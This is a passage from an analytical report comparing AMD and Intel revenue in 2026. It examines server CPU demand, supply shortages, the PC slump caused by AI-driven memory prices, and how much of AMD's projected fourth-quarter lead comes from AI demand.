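The number of processors grew much more slowly. Peddie estimates that AMD and Intel shipped 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter, up 23% from 6.59 million a year earlier. Mercury Research's estimate of the increase is similar, at 20%. Peddie puts AMD's share at 34.1%. Assuming that it was 28% a year earlier, which is between Mercury's figures for the quarters before and after, the growth divides up as follows:

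| Third quarter | Chips in 2025 (million) | Chips in 2026 (million) | Growth in chips | Growth in revenue | Growth in revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 1.85 | 2.77 | 50% | More than 100% | At least 33% |
| Intel | 4.74 | 5.36 | 13% | 78% | About 57% |

Most of Intel's growth therefore came from higher revenue per chip. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, partly explained this in July, saying in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that average selling prices had risen because customers bought a more expensive mix of products and because of "pricing actions", which in a shortage presumably means price increases.

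Revenue per processor also looks higher than it was because the segment's revenue includes custom chips, which Intel designs for particular customers. Sales of these chips more than doubled in the third quarter, but Intel did not give an amount. If they had grown from $250 million to $600 million, that growth would account for about a tenth of the segment's $3.2 billion increase, and revenue per processor would still have risen by more than 50%.

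AMD's sales also grew because it gained market share. If its share had stayed at 28%, it would have sold about 2.28 million chips in the third quarter of 2026. A little over half of its additional chips therefore came from its larger share, and the rest from growth in the market.

### Are agents the cause?

Both companies say AI agents are increasing demand. Lisa Su called agents the next "killer app" for CPUs in the cloud and said cloud providers had added significant EPYC capacity for them. AMD had already said in late 2025 that many customers were planning much larger CPU purchases because of AI. Peddie, who sells neither company's chips, also thinks agents are contributing to the number of CPUs sold and to the shift toward more expensive CPUs.

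But agents can't easily explain the growth in sales to ordinary businesses. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, quotes an executive at a company that builds systems with Intel chips as saying that its business customers were not yet building data centers for the sort of agents that need one CPU per GPU. This is only one firm's experience, but AMD's sales to businesses grew about as sharply as its sales to cloud companies.

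Demand has likely risen in part because customers who had put off buying CPUs to pay for AI systems now have servers from the early 2020s to replace. New processors with more cores cost more, so replacing old servers would raise revenue per chip even from customers that used no AI. Some customers may also have ordered early because they expected shortages or higher prices.

Companies' use of the word "AI" doesn't show whether AI has raised demand for server processors. Intel said its "AI-driven businesses" provided about 70% of second-quarter revenue, or roughly $11.3 billion. Its Data Center and AI segment had revenue of only $6.3 billion, so about $5 billion must have come from elsewhere, probably in large part from PC processors that Intel markets for AI.

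Neither AMD nor Intel discloses how many of its server CPUs customers use as hosts, for agents, for reinforcement learning or for work unrelated to AI. They may not know, because a cloud company can run an agent and a payroll program on the same server and change the balance from hour to hour.

AI is probably the main reason cloud companies are buying so many CPUs, since they are expanding their data centers largely for AI. The evidence that AI agents in particular are responsible is weaker. Measurements show that agents can use a lot of CPU time, but nobody has published how many CPUs cloud companies have bought for them.

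### Why the companies could not make enough

Intel could have sold more server processors if it had been able to make them. Supply shortages "meaningfully limited" its sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Intel. In April 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said demand was still ahead of supply for all its businesses, especially Xeon (Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026)). Martin reports that in October Tan named three obstacles:

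- **The Intel 3 process.** Too few working chips came from each wafer, and wafers took too long to pass through the factory. Both were improving.
- **Substrates.** A substrate is the layered base that connects a chip to the circuit board. Recent Xeon processors need an advanced kind, which has small silicon bridges inside it to link the separate dies, and the whole industry was short of the materials.
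- **An explosion in Israel.** An accident in October killed two workers at an Intel factory and shut it down. Intel expected to ship fewer of its older 10 nm server processors in the fourth quarter as a result.

Weak PC sales free up little manufacturing capacity for Intel's main server processors. Intel makes those processors, Xeon 6, on its Intel 3 process, but makes its newest PC chips on its 18A process. It could use spare 18A capacity for Xeon 6+, which it launched in the second quarter, but it would have to redesign Xeon 6 to make it on 18A.

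Intel is trying to make more server processors. It announced a €5 billion expansion for Xeons built on its Intel 3 process, and in July it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than $20 billion. But factories take time to equip, and adding more won't help if Intel can't get enough substrates.

AMD, by contrast, has to compete with TSMC's other customers for wafers, and it also needs substrates, packaging and memory. Its Venice CPUs and the compute dies of its MI455X accelerators both use TSMC's 2 nm process, so AMD must also decide how to divide its wafer supply between them.

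In May 2026 AMD said that server growth would accelerate as it increased supply to meet demand, which suggests that it too was short of chips. By November it was more confident. Wheatley reports that Su had visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan and said AMD had secured the components it needed for much higher production. Kovar reports that when an analyst asked whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, Su talked about strong demand and AMD's work with suppliers but did not clearly answer yes or no.

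### Did Intel's shortage send buyers to AMD?

The timing suggests that Intel's shortage of Xeons helped AMD gain share. AMD's share of x86 server processors rose by 3.1 percentage points in all of 2025, from 25.7% to 28.8%, and then by 4.4 points in the first quarter of 2026 alone, during the shortage. As Intel increased its output, AMD's gains slowed to 1.3 points in the second quarter and 1.0 in the third.

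If AMD had continued to gain share at its 2025 pace, it would have had about 31.1% in the third quarter instead of 35.5%. The difference of 4.4 percentage points, out of 8.13 million chips, is about 360,000 chips. At Sharma's average second-quarter price of $1,547, those chips would bring AMD about $550 million.

That is a reasonable guess at the effect of the shortage, but it could easily be too high. Turin was a strong product, so AMD might have gained share faster in 2026 even if Intel had had plenty of chips. AMD's limited supply also restricted how many customers it could take from Intel.

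Any switching probably happened mostly among large cloud companies. They already run both AMD and Intel processors, so they can change the mix without the months of testing that a new customer needs. The executive in Martin's report had not seen the shortages Intel described, and suspected that server makers such as Dell had set aside enough chips for ordinary business customers. But the large cloud companies were ready to buy everything available.

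### A $220 billion market, and the Arm-based rivals

AMD estimates that the server CPU market will be worth about $220 billion a year by 2030. AMD sells these processors, so it has an interest in persuading investors and suppliers that the market will be large. The estimate is part of a broader forecast. In its July slides, AMD (2026) put the total market for computing chips at about $2 trillion in 2030, up from $365 billion in 2025.

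Intel's Data Center and AI revenue and AMD's server revenue (probably a little over $4 billion) totaled about $11.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $46 billion at an annual rate. This revenue would have to grow by almost 50% a year to reach $220 billion in four years. Even if the number of chips grew by 25% a year, the average price would have to double over those four years. The required growth is somewhat lower if AMD's $220 billion estimate includes Arm-based processors, because the $46 billion excludes them.

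Growth that fast could last for a while. AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027, and Intel expects the industry's shipments to grow by a "strong double-digit" percentage in both 2026 and 2027. But some of the recent increase in revenue per chip is due to shortages, and prices could fall once supply catches up.

AMD and Intel would also have to share the market with processors based on the Arm instruction set. These include Amazon's Graviton, Microsoft's Cobalt, Google's Axion, and the Grace and Vera CPUs that Nvidia supplies with its accelerators. An Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs contains 36 Grace processors, so it needs no host processors from AMD or Intel.

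Agents may be easier to move to Arm than older business software because much of what they run is Python or code they can compile for either Arm or x86. x86 keeps an advantage when an agent works on a program that will run on x86 servers, because the agent should test it on the same kind of chip. High CPU prices give cloud companies another reason to use their own processors. Intel's Data Center and AI segment had an operating margin of 40% in the second quarter, and a cloud company that designs its own CPU can keep some of that profit.

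## Why does Intel expect its sales to fall in the fourth quarter?

Intel expects lower sales because PC makers are buying far fewer processors. AI data centers have taken so much of the world's memory supply that PCs have become more expensive, and fewer people are buying them. Revenue at Intel's PC business, the Client Computing and Physical AI Group, fell 5% from a year earlier to $8.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 49% of the company's total. According to 华尔街见闻's *英特尔：PC先塌，代工仍“稍后再说”* (2026), a Chinese account of Intel's call with analysts, the group's revenue also fell 9% from the second quarter, and Intel expects it to fall by more than 20% in the fourth.

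Intel also expects to lose about $300 million of fourth-quarter revenue because of the October explosion at its factory in Israel. A rough breakdown of its forecast looks like this:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the third quarter | 16.5 |
| PC chips, if sales fall by 20% | −1.6 |
| Sales lost because of the explosion | −0.3 |
| Growth in other businesses (the remainder) | +0.9 |
| Midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast | 15.5 |

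If PC sales fell by 25% instead, the other businesses would have to add $1.3 billion for Intel to reach the same midpoint.

If Intel had expected flat PC sales, the midpoint of its forecast would have been about $17.1 billion, slightly above AMD's $17.0 billion. AMD's expected lead therefore depends on the PC slump, although AMD would also have sold more without it. The midpoint of Intel's actual forecast is still 13% above the $13.7 billion it reported for the fourth quarter of 2025.

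### How AI data centers made PCs more expensive

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's DRAM, the working memory in PCs and servers. They also use DRAM to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI accelerators. 杨 explains in *英特暴跌！Q4指引远逊预期，内存涨价冲击PC需求、数据中心芯片供应受限* that the expansion of data centers raised demand for these companies' chips, which pushed up the price of laptops and desktops and reduced demand for those computers.

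Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DDR5 memory. One of AMD's Helios racks contains about 31 terabytes of HBM. At Micron's ratio, the same wafers could have supplied the memory for nearly 6,000 laptops with 16 GB each. The 258,000 MI400-family accelerators that analysts expected AMD to ship in 2026 would use enough wafer capacity for about 21 million of those laptops, and Nvidia sells far more accelerators than AMD. Data centers also buy large amounts of ordinary memory for their CPUs.

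Memory makers can't quickly expand production, because a new factory takes years to build and equip. They have favored the customers who pay most. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply more to larger customers, especially data centers. A cloud company can accept a high memory price if the alternative is to leave expensive accelerators unused, while a PC maker has to pass the cost on to laptop shoppers.

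HP, one of the largest PC makers, told investors in February 2026 that it expected memory and storage to make up about 35% of the cost of a PC's parts that year, up from the 15–18% it had estimated a quarter earlier. If the other parts of a laptop cost $500, memory and storage would have gone from about $100 to $270, raising the total from $600 to $770. The increase matters most for cheap laptops. An extra $170 might persuade someone to keep an old machine instead of buying a $500 one, but would matter less to a company buying $2,000 workstations.

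PC shipments had fallen sharply by the third quarter:

| Research firm | PCs shipped in Q3 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Implied shipments in Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 55.4 million | −22.4% | 71.4 million |
| Counterpoint | 57 million | −21% | 72.2 million |

EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026) gives estimates from Gartner and Counterpoint, which differ slightly on how many PCs the industry ships but agree that it shipped 15 to 16 million fewer than a year earlier. Gartner blamed the cost of memory and storage, scarce components and a smaller choice of affordable PCs. Counterpoint said higher prices made it harder for consumers to justify replacing a PC, and forecast a 27% decline for the fourth quarter.

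Expensive memory is probably the main cause of the decline, but it may not be the only one. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many people and companies replaced their PCs around that time. PC shipments would probably have fallen somewhat from that high level even if memory had stayed cheap. Corporate IT departments also have less money for laptops, according to MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026).

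Intel estimates that the PC market will shrink by about 12% in 2026 and by more than 20% in the second half. These figures imply that first-half shipments were nearly level with 2025, so most of the decline came within a few months. Intel expects the market to shrink by about another 10% in 2027, which would leave it about a fifth smaller than in 2025.

### Why processor sales can fall faster than PC sales

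Intel's PC revenue fell by only 5% in the third quarter, although PC shipments fell by more than 20%. Part of the difference is probably because the PCs that people stopped buying tended to contain cheap processors. Timing also matters, because Intel records a sale when it supplies a processor to a PC maker or distributor, often weeks or months before anyone buys the finished computer. PC makers can therefore keep ordering processors for a while after their own sales weaken, and end up with too many.

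They reached that point in the autumn. Martin quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as saying that the correction had sped up over the previous two months because PC makers were "aggressively managing inventory". A simplified example shows what this does to Intel. Suppose a PC maker sells 100 computers a quarter and keeps enough processors in stock for half a quarter. Its sales then drop to 80, so it needs a smaller stock as well:

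| | Before | Quarter when sales drop | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs sold | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Processors in stock at the end | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Processors bought | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The PC maker's sales fall by 20%, but its processor orders fall by 30% because it uses up ten processors it already has. In the next quarter, its orders rise even though PC sales have not recovered.

Intel expects PC makers to keep reducing their stocks until at least the first quarter of 2027. After that, its processor sales could improve a little even while PC sales remain weak. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, said the PC slowdown would last at least through the first half of 2027. Tan linked a recovery to memory prices and supply, which Intel does not control. According to some forecasts cited in TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026), the memory shortage will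 not ease significantly before 2028.

The slump may have surprised Intel as well as analysts. Its third-quarter PC revenue was below the company's own expectations, according to 华尔街见闻, and about $0.9 billion below the $8.98 billion analysts had expected. Server processor sales offset most of that shortfall. EconoTimes' *Intel Forecasts Fourth-Quarter EPS Below Consensus After Q3 Beat* (2026) reports that Intel's Data Center and AI revenue was 11.1%, or about $0.7 billion, above analysts' average estimate, so total revenue was close to what they expected.

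### The explosion in Israel

The explosion happened on 14 October at Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel. *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the site makes chips on the Intel 7 process, which was already short of capacity. The factory mostly makes server processors, so the explosion reduced the supply of products that customers were waiting for, while the PC slump reduced demand for PC chips.

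Production stopped for two weeks. Zinsner told Reuters that Intel expected to lose about $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter and a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027. The effect lasts longer than the shutdown because a wafer takes months to process, and Intel then has to package and test the chips. Some processors in production in October would not have reached customers until the new year. Intel was still checking which wafers in the factory were usable, so the final loss could be larger or smaller.

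Lower PC demand could free some capacity to make up for this. Intel makes both older PC processors and older Xeons on its Intel 7 process, and in January 2026 it said it was shifting as much of its scarce capacity as it could from PC chips to server chips. But it can't make Xeons from wafers already partly processed into PC chips.

The PC slump is by far the larger problem. When an analyst on the October call asked about the gap between Intel's forecast and analysts' expectations, Zinsner attributed $300 million of it to Israel and most of the rest to PCs.

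### Why AMD has less to lose

AMD depends less on PCs than Intel does. TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026) gives AMD's sales of PC processors and gaming products in the third quarter:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of company revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, PC group | 8.1 | 49% | −5% |
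| AMD, PC processors | 2.9 | 22% | +7% |
| AMD, gaming | 0.8 | 6% | −40% |

If both companies' PC processor sales fell by 20%, Intel would lose about $1.6 billion and AMD about $0.6 billion. The $1.0 billion difference in AMD's favor is two-thirds of its expected lead for the fourth quarter. If AMD's gaming revenue also fell by 20%, the difference would be $0.9 billion.

AMD's PC sales grew mainly because of processors for laptops and mini PCs. But AMD did not necessarily take most of the business Intel lost. AMD's PC revenue rose by only about $0.2 billion from a year earlier, while Intel's fell by about $0.4 billion, and Intel expects a further drop of at least $1.6 billion in a single quarter. AMD may also feel the slump later than Intel if PC makers still have AMD processors to use up.

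The 40% drop in AMD's gaming revenue came from both console chips and graphics cards. Higher memory prices have made both consoles and graphics cards more expensive, and Lisa Su said that consumer sales had slowed as a result. Console-chip sales would have fallen anyway, because the PlayStation 5 and the current Xbox came out in November 2020 and most people who want one already have it. In February 2026, before the worst of the PC slump, Su had said that AMD expected its console-chip revenue to fall by a significant double-digit percentage that year because the consoles were so old.

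AMD is planning for the PC market to shrink by a double-digit percentage in 2027, and Intel forecasts a drop of about 10%. AMD hopes to do better than the market with new Ryzen processors and more sales to businesses. PCs should also make up a smaller share of AMD's revenue as its other sales grow. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, expects data centers to provide more than 80% of revenue in 2027, up from 63% in the third quarter of 2026.

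AI therefore helps AMD overtake Intel in two ways. It adds to AMD's data-center sales, and it makes memory expensive, which reduces sales of the PC processors that Intel relies on more than AMD does.

### What analysts expected, and how far Intel's shares fell

Reports differ on how much revenue analysts had expected Intel to forecast. Martin gives an average of $15.61 billion, which would make the midpoint of Intel's forecast only slightly disappointing. But *Intel signals slower growth as PC market remains under pressure* (Rooprai and Cherney, 2026), a Reuters report, gives $17.07 billion, based on LSEG data. Bloomberg's average was $17.0 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *内存涨价、工厂爆炸，英特尔业绩不及预期股价暴跌23%* (2026), and MarketWatch gives $17.1 billion. The correct figure is almost certainly about $17 billion, since several separate compilations agree on it.

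Analysts expected revenue of $17.07 billion from Intel and $16.2 billion from AMD, which would have kept Intel about $0.9 billion ahead. The companies' forecasts instead put AMD $1.5 billion ahead, a change of $2.4 billion. Intel's weak forecast accounts for about two-thirds of that change, and AMD's strong one for the other third. If analysts had expected only $15.61 billion from Intel, they would already have expected AMD to lead.

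Intel's forecast was about 9% below the Reuters average for revenue, but its forecast of adjusted profit, 25 cents a share, was 42% below the expected 43 cents. Reports of the fall in its share price vary mainly because they measured it at different times:

| Time | Fall in Intel's share price |
|---|---|
| Thursday 29 October, normal trading, before the results | 3.6% |
| Thursday evening, after-hours trading | 16% to 23% |
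| Friday 30 October, during the day | At times more than 30% |
| Friday's close | 28.6% |

The last three rows all compare the price with Thursday's close, so they should not be added together. The 16% figure comes from Martin's early report, and 凤凰网科技 later recorded a fall of 23.4%. The figure of more than 30% comes from ServerNews' *Акции Intel обрушились более чем на 30 %* (2026), published before trading ended on Friday. Dow Jones' *Intel Down Over 28%, on Track for Record Percent Decrease* (2026) put the shares at $65.70 that morning, down $26.37, which implies a Thursday close of $92.07. TechSpot gives Friday's closing price as $65.76 and calls the day Intel's worst since July 1974.

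Investors were reacting to more than PCs. On the same call, Tan gave no timetable for revenue from large outside foundry customers, and Zinsner said Intel would probably spend more cash than it generated in 2027. Concern about AI spending had also affected other technology shares that week. Intel's shares had already fallen about 35% from their record close of $140.94 on 22 June before the company published its results. Even after Friday's fall, they were up about 78% since the start of the year.

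## How much of the reversal comes from AI data-center demand?

AI accelerators account for about two-thirds of what AMD has gained on Intel since 2023, but only about a third of what it has gained since 2020, when Intel's lead was largest. About half of that lead had disappeared before AMD sold accelerators in large quantities, mostly because Intel's sales fell. AI has also raised sales of ordinary server processors, but by similar amounts at both companies, so it had little effect on which is larger.

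### Revenue by segment

Most of the figures below for the third quarter of 2026 come from Blackwood's reports on AMD and Intel. AMD's Embedded revenue comes from Eastmoney, and the figure for Intel's "other businesses" is Intel's total minus its other listed segments. AMD's segments don't quite add up to its total because of rounding.

| Company and business | Revenue ($ billion) | Change from a year earlier |
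|---|---|---|
| AMD, Data Center | 8.5 | +97% |
| AMD, PC processors | 2.9 | +7% |
| AMD, gaming | 0.8 | −40% |
| AMD, Embedded | 1.1 | +29% |
| **AMD, total** | **13.4** | **+45%** |
| Intel, Data Center and AI | 7.3 | +78% |
| Intel, PC group | 8.1 | −5% |
| Intel, Foundry | 6.7 | +58% |
| Intel, other businesses | 0.7 | not comparable |
| Intel, sales between segments | −6.3 | |
| **Intel, total** | **16.5** | **+21%** |

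All of AMD's revenue growth over the year came from its Data Center segment. Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* gives the segment's revenue as $4.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025. So Data Center revenue grew by $4.2 billion, while total revenue grew by $4.1 billion. Combined revenue from AMD's other businesses fell from $4.9 billion to $4.8 billion.

The same is true of Intel. Its data-center revenue rose by $3.2 billion and its total revenue by $2.9 billion. After a year of heavy spending on AI, AMD's data-center revenue had grown by only about $1.0 billion more than Intel's, and Intel still finished the quarter $3.1 billion ahead in total revenue. AMD's fourth-quarter forecast is higher than Intel's because AMD expects its data-center sales to grow much faster that quarter, while Intel expects its PC sales to drop.

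### Accelerators and server CPUs within AMD's total

AMD expects accelerators to overtake server CPUs, which is the best clue to how its Data Center revenue will divide in the fourth quarter. This comes from a Chinese summary of the November call that Eastmoney published with a partly automated translation, so it is worth checking against other figures.

The size of AMD's Data Center segment is fairly clear. AMD told analysts that the segment's revenue would more than double in 2026, from $16.6 billion in 2025. Revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 was $21.0 billion, so the fourth quarter has to bring in more than $12.2 billion to meet that forecast. This matches the estimate obtained from AMD's total revenue forecast by assuming that sales in its other businesses stay level at $4.8 billion.

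Accelerators would then need at least $6.1 billion to overtake CPUs. The Next Platform's *AMD finally makes more money on GPUs than CPUs in a quarter* (2026) estimates that EPYC processors brought in $2.51 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. If that doubled, CPUs would bring in about $5.0 billion and accelerators about $7.2 billion. CPUs would stay ahead only if their revenue grew to about 2.4 times what it was a year earlier. That is possible, since AMD's server sales more than doubled in the third quarter, but the statement in the Chinese summary still looks plausible.

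| Quarter | AMD Data Center ($ billion) | Accelerators | Server CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 5.4 | 2.65 | 2.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 8.5 | at most 4.0 | at least 4.5 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 12.2 | 6.1 to 7.2 | 5.0 to 6.1 |

The first row is The Next Platform's estimate, which leaves about $0.2 billion for other products. The second uses Sharma's figure for server revenue and treats the rest as accelerators. Sharma's growth rate implies that server revenue was about $2.25 billion in the second quarter of 2025. If server revenue was no lower in the third quarter of 2025, doubling it gives at least $4.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

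By these estimates, accelerator revenue had already passed CPU revenue once, at the end of 2025, helped by $390 million in sales to China, but it then fell behind. Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first-quarter results, driven by skyrocketing data center CPU demand* (2026) reports that AMD acknowledged a drop in accelerator sales from the previous quarter, while CPU demand was at a record. Accelerators would therefore retake the lead in the fourth quarter of 2026, with more than twice the revenue they had at the end of 2025.

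AMD's AI category has also broadened to include the Helios components that AMD sells to the manufacturers who assemble the racks, according to Morgan (2026) in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*. Some of the growth in "AI revenue" therefore comes from network cards and other parts. If AMD also counted the racks' host processors in this category, and all $6.1 billion came from complete sets of Helios chips, nearly half a billion dollars of it would be CPU revenue, assuming a price of $10,000 per processor.

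Morgan argues that AMD has kept pace with a rapidly growing market for AI systems but has not taken share from Nvidia. Nvidia's data-center business grew faster than AMD's in the latest quarter, which supports this. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the growth in AMD's accelerator revenue mainly to customers spending far more on AI.

### When AMD passed Intel in data centers

AMD's reported data-center revenue first exceeded Intel's in the third quarter of 2024, by $3.5 billion to $3.3 billion. Zuhair's *AMD Overtakes Intel In Quarterly Datacenter Revenue For The First Time* bases the comparison on the companies' own results.

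Intel then changed what it counted. In early 2025 it moved part of its networking business into the data-center segment, which raised the segment's revenue for the third quarter of 2024 to a little over $4 billion. On that basis, AMD was still behind in 2024 and took the lead a year later:

| Quarter | AMD Data Center ($ billion) | Intel Data Center and AI ($ billion) | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
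| Q1 2025 | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.2 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3 | 4.1 | +0.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 5.4 | 4.7 | +0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 5.1 | +0.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 6.3 | +0.4 |
| Q3 2026 | 8.5 | 7.3 | +1.2 |

By the first quarter of 2026, AMD had been ahead of Intel in data center revenue for two quarters, even on Intel's broader definition, though TweakTown's *For the first time, AMD has overtaken Intel in data center revenue* (2026) dates the change to that quarter.

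AMD needed accelerators to pass Intel in data-center revenue. They brought in roughly $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Without them, AMD would have had about $2.0 billion of data-center revenue against Intel's $3.3 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD's server CPUs probably brought in between $4.5 billion and $5.0 billion, still well below the $7.3 billion in Intel's data-center segment. The comparison is a little unfair to AMD, since Intel's segment also includes networking and custom chips. In x86 server processors alone, AMD still trailed Intel early in 2026, with 46% of revenue according to Mercury Research.

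### What moved the gap

AMD's growth supplies 78% of the expected $4.6 billion swing between the third and fourth quarters, and Intel's decline supplies the rest.

AMD expects $6.7 billion more revenue than in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Intel expects $1.8 billion more. The $4.9 billion swing toward AMD over that year therefore comes entirely from AMD's larger increase. Intel's forecast is a decline only when compared with the middle of 2026, because its sales rose sharply then and are expected to lose part of that gain.

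Breaking the changes down by business gives a more consistent picture. Intel has not published forecasts by segment, so the figures below assume that its PC revenue falls by 20% in the fourth quarter and that its smaller businesses stay level. Its data-center business would then bring in about $7.9 billion.

| Change to Q4 2026 ($ billion) | From Q3 2026 | From Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, data centers | +3.6 | +6.8 |
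| AMD, everything else | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Intel, data centers | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Intel, everything else | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| **AMD's gain on Intel** | **4.6** | **4.9** |

Data centers account for $3.0 billion (3.6 minus 0.6), or 65%, of the quarterly swing and $3.6 billion, or 73%, of the yearly one. Most of the rest comes from the decline in Intel's PC business. The data-center percentages are probably a little high, because Intel expects PC revenue to fall by more than 20%. If it fell by 25%, Intel's data centers would have to bring in $0.4 billion more to reach the same total, and data centers would account for 57% of the quarterly swing and 65% of the yearly one.

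Neither comparison has an ideal starting quarter. The third quarter of 2026 was strong for Intel, and comparing it with the fourth ignores seasonal changes in PC and console sales. Comparing the fourth quarter with the same quarter of 2025 avoids the seasonal problem, but Intel was short of server chips at the time, and AMD's revenue included unexpected sales to China. However, the two comparisons give similar answers.

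In the yearly figures, accelerators account for nearly all of the data-center part of AMD's gain on Intel. AMD is on course to add between $3.5 billion and $4.6 billion in revenue from accelerators, and between $2.5 billion and $3.6 billion from server CPUs. Intel's data-center business, which sells mostly CPUs, would add $3.2 billion, roughly canceling out AMD's CPU gain.

AMD also needed CPU growth to keep up with Intel while accelerator sales moved it ahead. If its CPU revenue had not grown over the past year, AMD would be forecasting no more than $14.5 billion, and Intel's forecast would still be higher.

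### Changing one part of the forecast

Another way to judge each cause is to remove it and see whether AMD would still lead.

| Assumption for Q4 2026 | AMD ($ billion) | Intel ($ billion) | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as published | 17.0 | 15.5 | AMD by 1.5 |
| Intel's total revenue stays at its Q3 level | 17.0 | 16.5 | AMD by 0.5 |
| Intel's PC revenue stays at its Q3 level | 17.0 | 17.1 | Intel by 0.1 |
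| AMD's total revenue stays at its Q3 level | 13.4 | 15.5 | Intel by 2.1 |
| AMD's accelerator revenue stays at its Q3 level | at most 14.9 | 15.5 | Intel by at least 0.6 |

Whether AMD needs Intel's decline to come out ahead depends on which part of Intel's revenue is held level. Holding only PC revenue level is more realistic, and it leaves the two companies practically tied. Holding Intel's total revenue level leaves AMD narrowly ahead, but it would mean that Intel's server business stops growing when its PC business stops shrinking. There is little reason to expect this, since Intel makes its newest server and PC chips mostly on different processes.

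This calculation is also biased, because it restores Intel's PC sales but not AMD's, and a healthier PC market would help both companies. A 4% increase in AMD's PC revenue would be enough to close the $0.1 billion gap. The PC slump therefore turns a near tie into a clear lead for AMD.

The accelerator result is more robust. AMD's accelerators brought in at most about $4.0 billion in the third quarter, and AMD needs at least $4.6 billion from them in the fourth to match Intel. To overtake Intel this year, AMD therefore needs the rapid increase in Helios shipments that it has forecast for the fourth quarter.

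AMD would probably have made up part of the lost revenue if accelerator sales had stayed level. Its Venice processors use the same TSMC process as the compute dies in its MI455X accelerators, so it could have made more CPUs, which customers wanted. Morgan writes that demand from AI agents let every CPU maker sell out in 2026 at whatever prices it chose. But switching production takes months, and accelerator memory and unfinished racks can't be used to make CPUs, so AMD could not have replaced $2 billion of accelerator sales within the quarter.

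### Three definitions of AI demand

The narrowest reasonable definition of AI demand counts only AMD's accelerators, and the widest counts both companies' entire data-center segments. A definition in between would count accelerators plus the server CPUs that customers buy because of AI. Neither company publishes its revenue from those CPUs, so the table below shows two cases, attributing half or all of the past year's growth in server revenue to AI. It uses $6.1 billion for AMD's accelerators and treats Intel's accelerator sales as zero because they are very small.

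| What counts as AI demand | AMD's AI revenue ($ billion) | Intel's AI revenue ($ billion) | AMD without it | Intel without it | Intel's lead without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 6.1 | 0 | 10.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Accelerators and half of server growth | 7.9 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| Accelerators and all server growth | 9.7 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| Whole data-center segments | 12.2 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 2.8 |

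With AI revenue removed, Intel is larger than AMD in every row. AI demand makes up 36% of AMD's forecast revenue by the narrowest definition and 72% by the widest. The choice of definition has little effect on the comparison with Intel, because counting more CPUs as AI products removes similar amounts of revenue from both companies.

The widest definition makes AI look less important to AMD's lead because it also removes Intel's large server business. It also counts processors that run payroll systems, shop websites and other work unrelated to AI. AMD's data-center segment had revenue of about $1.6 billion a quarter in 2023, when accelerators were a small part of it. Customers would still need most of those CPUs if they stopped using AI.

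Accelerators are easier to measure, but counting only accelerators leaves out the CPUs that run agents' tools or serve as hosts. The definition in between comes closest to what people usually mean by AI demand. But server revenue also grew because customers replaced old machines and a shortage raised prices, and some of the CPUs sold in 2025 were already for AI. The true figure could fall outside the range given by the two assumptions, though it would have to be far outside to put AMD ahead.

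### Adding the effect on PCs

None of these definitions includes the effect of the AI-driven memory shortage on PC sales. The shortage probably caused much, but not all, of the $1.6 billion drop in Intel's PC revenue between the third and fourth quarters.

If memory prices caused three-quarters of the drop, they would account for $1.2 billion of AMD's gain on Intel. Adding the $3.0 billion from data centers gives $4.2 billion, about nine-tenths of the quarterly swing. If memory prices caused only half of the drop, the total would still be more than four-fifths of the swing. Both estimates of AI's role are on the high side because they include all data-center growth, whether or not it came from AI demand.

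The PC effect does not depend on AMD's success in AI. Nvidia's accelerators use much more high-bandwidth memory than AMD's, so PCs would have become more expensive even if AMD had never made an accelerator. The PC slump would still have helped AMD gain on Intel, but AMD would have remained much smaller.

In the row that removes accelerators and all server growth, AMD has $7.3 billion of revenue and Intel has $12.3 billion. Without the AI boom, memory would also be cheaper, which might restore the $1.6 billion of Intel's PC sales and perhaps $0.5 billion of AMD's sales of PC and console chips. Intel would then lead by about $6 billion, between its average quarterly leads in 2024 ($6.8 billion) and 2025 ($4.6 billion).

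This is only a rough guide. Without AI, customers might have spent some of the same money on ordinary servers several years earlier, when GPU systems were taking a growing share of their budgets. AMD would also have had more engineers to work on CPUs. Both effects are hard to quantify, but the earlier server spending would have helped Intel more than AMD, because Intel then sold most of the world's server processors.

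### How far the gap had closed before AI mattered

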